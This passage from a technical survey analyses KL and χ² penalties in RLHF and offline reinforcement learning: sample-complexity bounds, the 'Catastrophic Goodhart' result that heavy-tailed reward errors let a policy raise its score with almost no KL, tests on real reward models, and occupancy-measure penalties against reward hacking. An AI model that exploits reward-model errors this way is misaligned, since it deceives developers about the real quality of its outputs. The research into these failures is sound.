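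Learning without the margins is possible, but the known guarantee is much worse at small β. Ji and colleagues cite an algorithm that computes the tilted policy directly from the fitted rewards. Its guarantee contains an additional factor of exp(1/β), which also limits the probability ratio. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Sequential problems add the horizon. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies Markov decision processes whose transitions are random and unknown. Let K be the number of state-action pairs, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and C the largest ratio between how often the best regularized policy and the data visit a pair. Some problems need at least on the order of

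KCH³/(ε max{ε, β})

records. For a fixed β the number grows like 1/ε, and once ε exceeds β it grows like 1/ε², as in the bandit result.

A pessimistic algorithm achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H. It computes Q-values step by step and subtracts a margin based on the observed variance at each state-action pair. For smaller β, the general guarantee grows like H⁴ instead of H³. But a β of 1.4H is a very strong penalty. The total discounted reward is at most H, so the best regularized policy's KL from the reference over a whole trajectory is at most H/β, which is 0.71 nats at β = 1.4H. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 8 nats for a response of 24 tokens.

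When the reference policy collected the data, the penalty also helps to ensure coverage. With deterministic transitions, as in text generation, the tilted policy gives each trajectory at most exp(H/β) times its reference probability. This bound fails with random transitions because the ratio also depends on how the transitions turned out. Liu proves a weaker bound for this case. If an event has probability p under the best regularized policy, its probability under the reference is at least a constant times p raised to a power slightly above 1, and this power grows with H/β. When β is at least 1.4H, this is enough to learn from reference data without assuming coverage.

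When β is small, the KL penalty alone can fail even if the data cover the best regularized policy well. The plug-in estimator treats the observed averages as the true values and solves the regularized problem exactly. Liu shows that it can lose a constant fraction of the highest possible reward when one state has many rarely seen actions and β is below about H/log n. The pessimistic estimator avoids this loss. The threshold has the same logarithmic form as in Huang's four-action example, because a penalty that weak lets even an action seen about once in n records gain a large share of the probability.

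These results all measure the uncertainty about rewards or transitions that more data would reduce. They don't cover a reward model that stays wrong no matter how much data the developer collects.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a small KL guarantees a good result when the reward model has lasting errors. It writes the score U as the sum of a true value V and an error X, and finds that the answer depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls as their size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and light-tailed otherwise.

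The construction takes all responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Their relative probabilities stay the same, as do those of the remaining responses. These responses score at least t, so the change adds at least about c to the average score. If Q is their original total probability, the KL is approximately

(c/t) log[c/(tQ)].

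With heavy tails, log(1/Q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises. The gain in average score stays at least c, and c can be arbitrarily large.

The next table uses c = 10 and covers only errors. In the first two rows, the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. In the last two, it is e^(−t), so the errors are light-tailed.

| Tail | Threshold t | New probability above t | Gain in score | KL | Mean squared weight |
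|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| Light | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | Above 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 | Far larger still |

With heavy tails, a policy can achieve the full gain with almost no KL by writing an extremely overrated response once in 100,000 attempts. With light tails, this construction needs about 10 nats for a gain of 10, and even the exponentially tilted policy, which achieves that gain with the lowest possible KL, needs 7.6 nats.

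If the true value V is light-tailed, it doesn't rise with the score, because its average under the new policy must approach its average under the reference as the KL goes to zero. So the score can grow without limit while the policy is no better than the reference. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues used explains why the score and V behave differently. Its limit on the gain in a quantity f depends on the average of exp(f) under the reference. That average is finite after suitable rescaling if f is light-tailed, but it is infinite if f is heavy-tailed, so the inequality then gives no limit.

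A χ² penalty requires a weaker assumption, which is that the error has finite variance. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error can then rise by at most its standard deviation times √(2D_χ²). In the heavy-tailed rows above, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a gain of 15 requires a mean squared weight of at least 300. If the variance is infinite, this protection fails too.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the problem can occur without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the errors in the scores are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average. They suggest bounding the reward, but warn that this can distort it. For instance, capping a trading system's profits removes its incentive to distinguish large losses or gains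 from even larger ones.

### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward scores have heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed.

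Sampling can't reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest Starling score. The best one they found scored only about two points above typical text, and its log probability under the chat model was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Selecting good responses in the ordinary way would raise it far more at the same KL.

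The evidence comes from only two models, both from before 2025, and a search over more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences can miss the worst ones. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Even when the errors are heavy-tailed, many other policies also have a high penalized reward, so the researchers say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They still consider the failure likely in many cases where developers simply rely on KL regularization, for example by adjusting β to hold the KL at a fixed target.

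Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the tilted policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. This seems to contradict the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the results differ because real errors depend on the true value.

Dependence between the error and the true value V can cause a failure even if the errors average to zero at every level of V. In their example, V is standard normal. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Almost every response with a very high score has an ordinary true value and a large error. Headline C is a simpler case. Its error can't be heavy-tailed, since click rates lie between 0 and 1, but the overrated action is also the worst one, so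 reverse KL with a small β still fails.

### Penalties on the states a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable but imperfect reward, or proxy, as one whose values correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In the headline log, the estimated and true click rates have a correlation of 0.80 under the logging policy, so the estimated click rate is a proxy, and the greedy learner's choice of C counts as reward hacking.

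The correlation r leads to a guarantee of the same kind as before. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has variance 1. A policy can raise the average of that error by at most √(2D_χ²), so

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) { gain in proxy − √[2(1 − r²) D_χ²] }.

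In the headline example, this guarantees that always showing B earns at least 0.09 more than the logging policy, and it actually earns 0.22 more. Always showing C could earn up to 0.42 less under the bound, and it actually earns 0.38 less. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

In sequential problems, the distributions in this bound are occupancy measures, which give the share of discounted time a policy spends in each state taking each action. RLHF and much of offline reinforcement learning instead penalize the difference between action distributions in the states the new policy visits. Suppose a policy begins with a choice that the base policy makes once in 100 episodes, then copies the base policy for the remaining 99 steps. The KL is 4.6 at the first step and zero at the others, so it averages 0.046 per step. But if the first choice leads to states the base policy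 rarely visits, the new policy spends almost all its time where the proxy may be wrong. The KL between the occupancy measures is about 4.6, and their χ² divergence is about 50.

Laidlaw and colleagues can't compute occupancy measures directly, so they train a second network to distinguish one policy's states and actions from the other's, and estimate the divergence from its output. They tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of the vehicles and the true reward was the negative of the total commute time.

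Penalties on occupancy measures gave higher true reward than penalties on action distributions in every environment. In some, it was hard to find a weight for the action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a real improvement over the base policy. χ² penalties were less sensitive to their weight than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward. For language models, the token penalties already sum to the KL between complete responses, so switching from KL to χ² probably matters more there than switching from action distributions to occupancy measures.

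Kwa and colleagues point out that occupancy measures don't solve the problem of heavy tails if the penalty is still KL. The χ² version depends on the choice of base policy, because a proxy that correlates with the true reward under one policy may not correlate with it under another. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* objects that the method optimizes against one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for broader classes of correlated proxies. The paper instead treats the choice of policy as a robust optimization problem.
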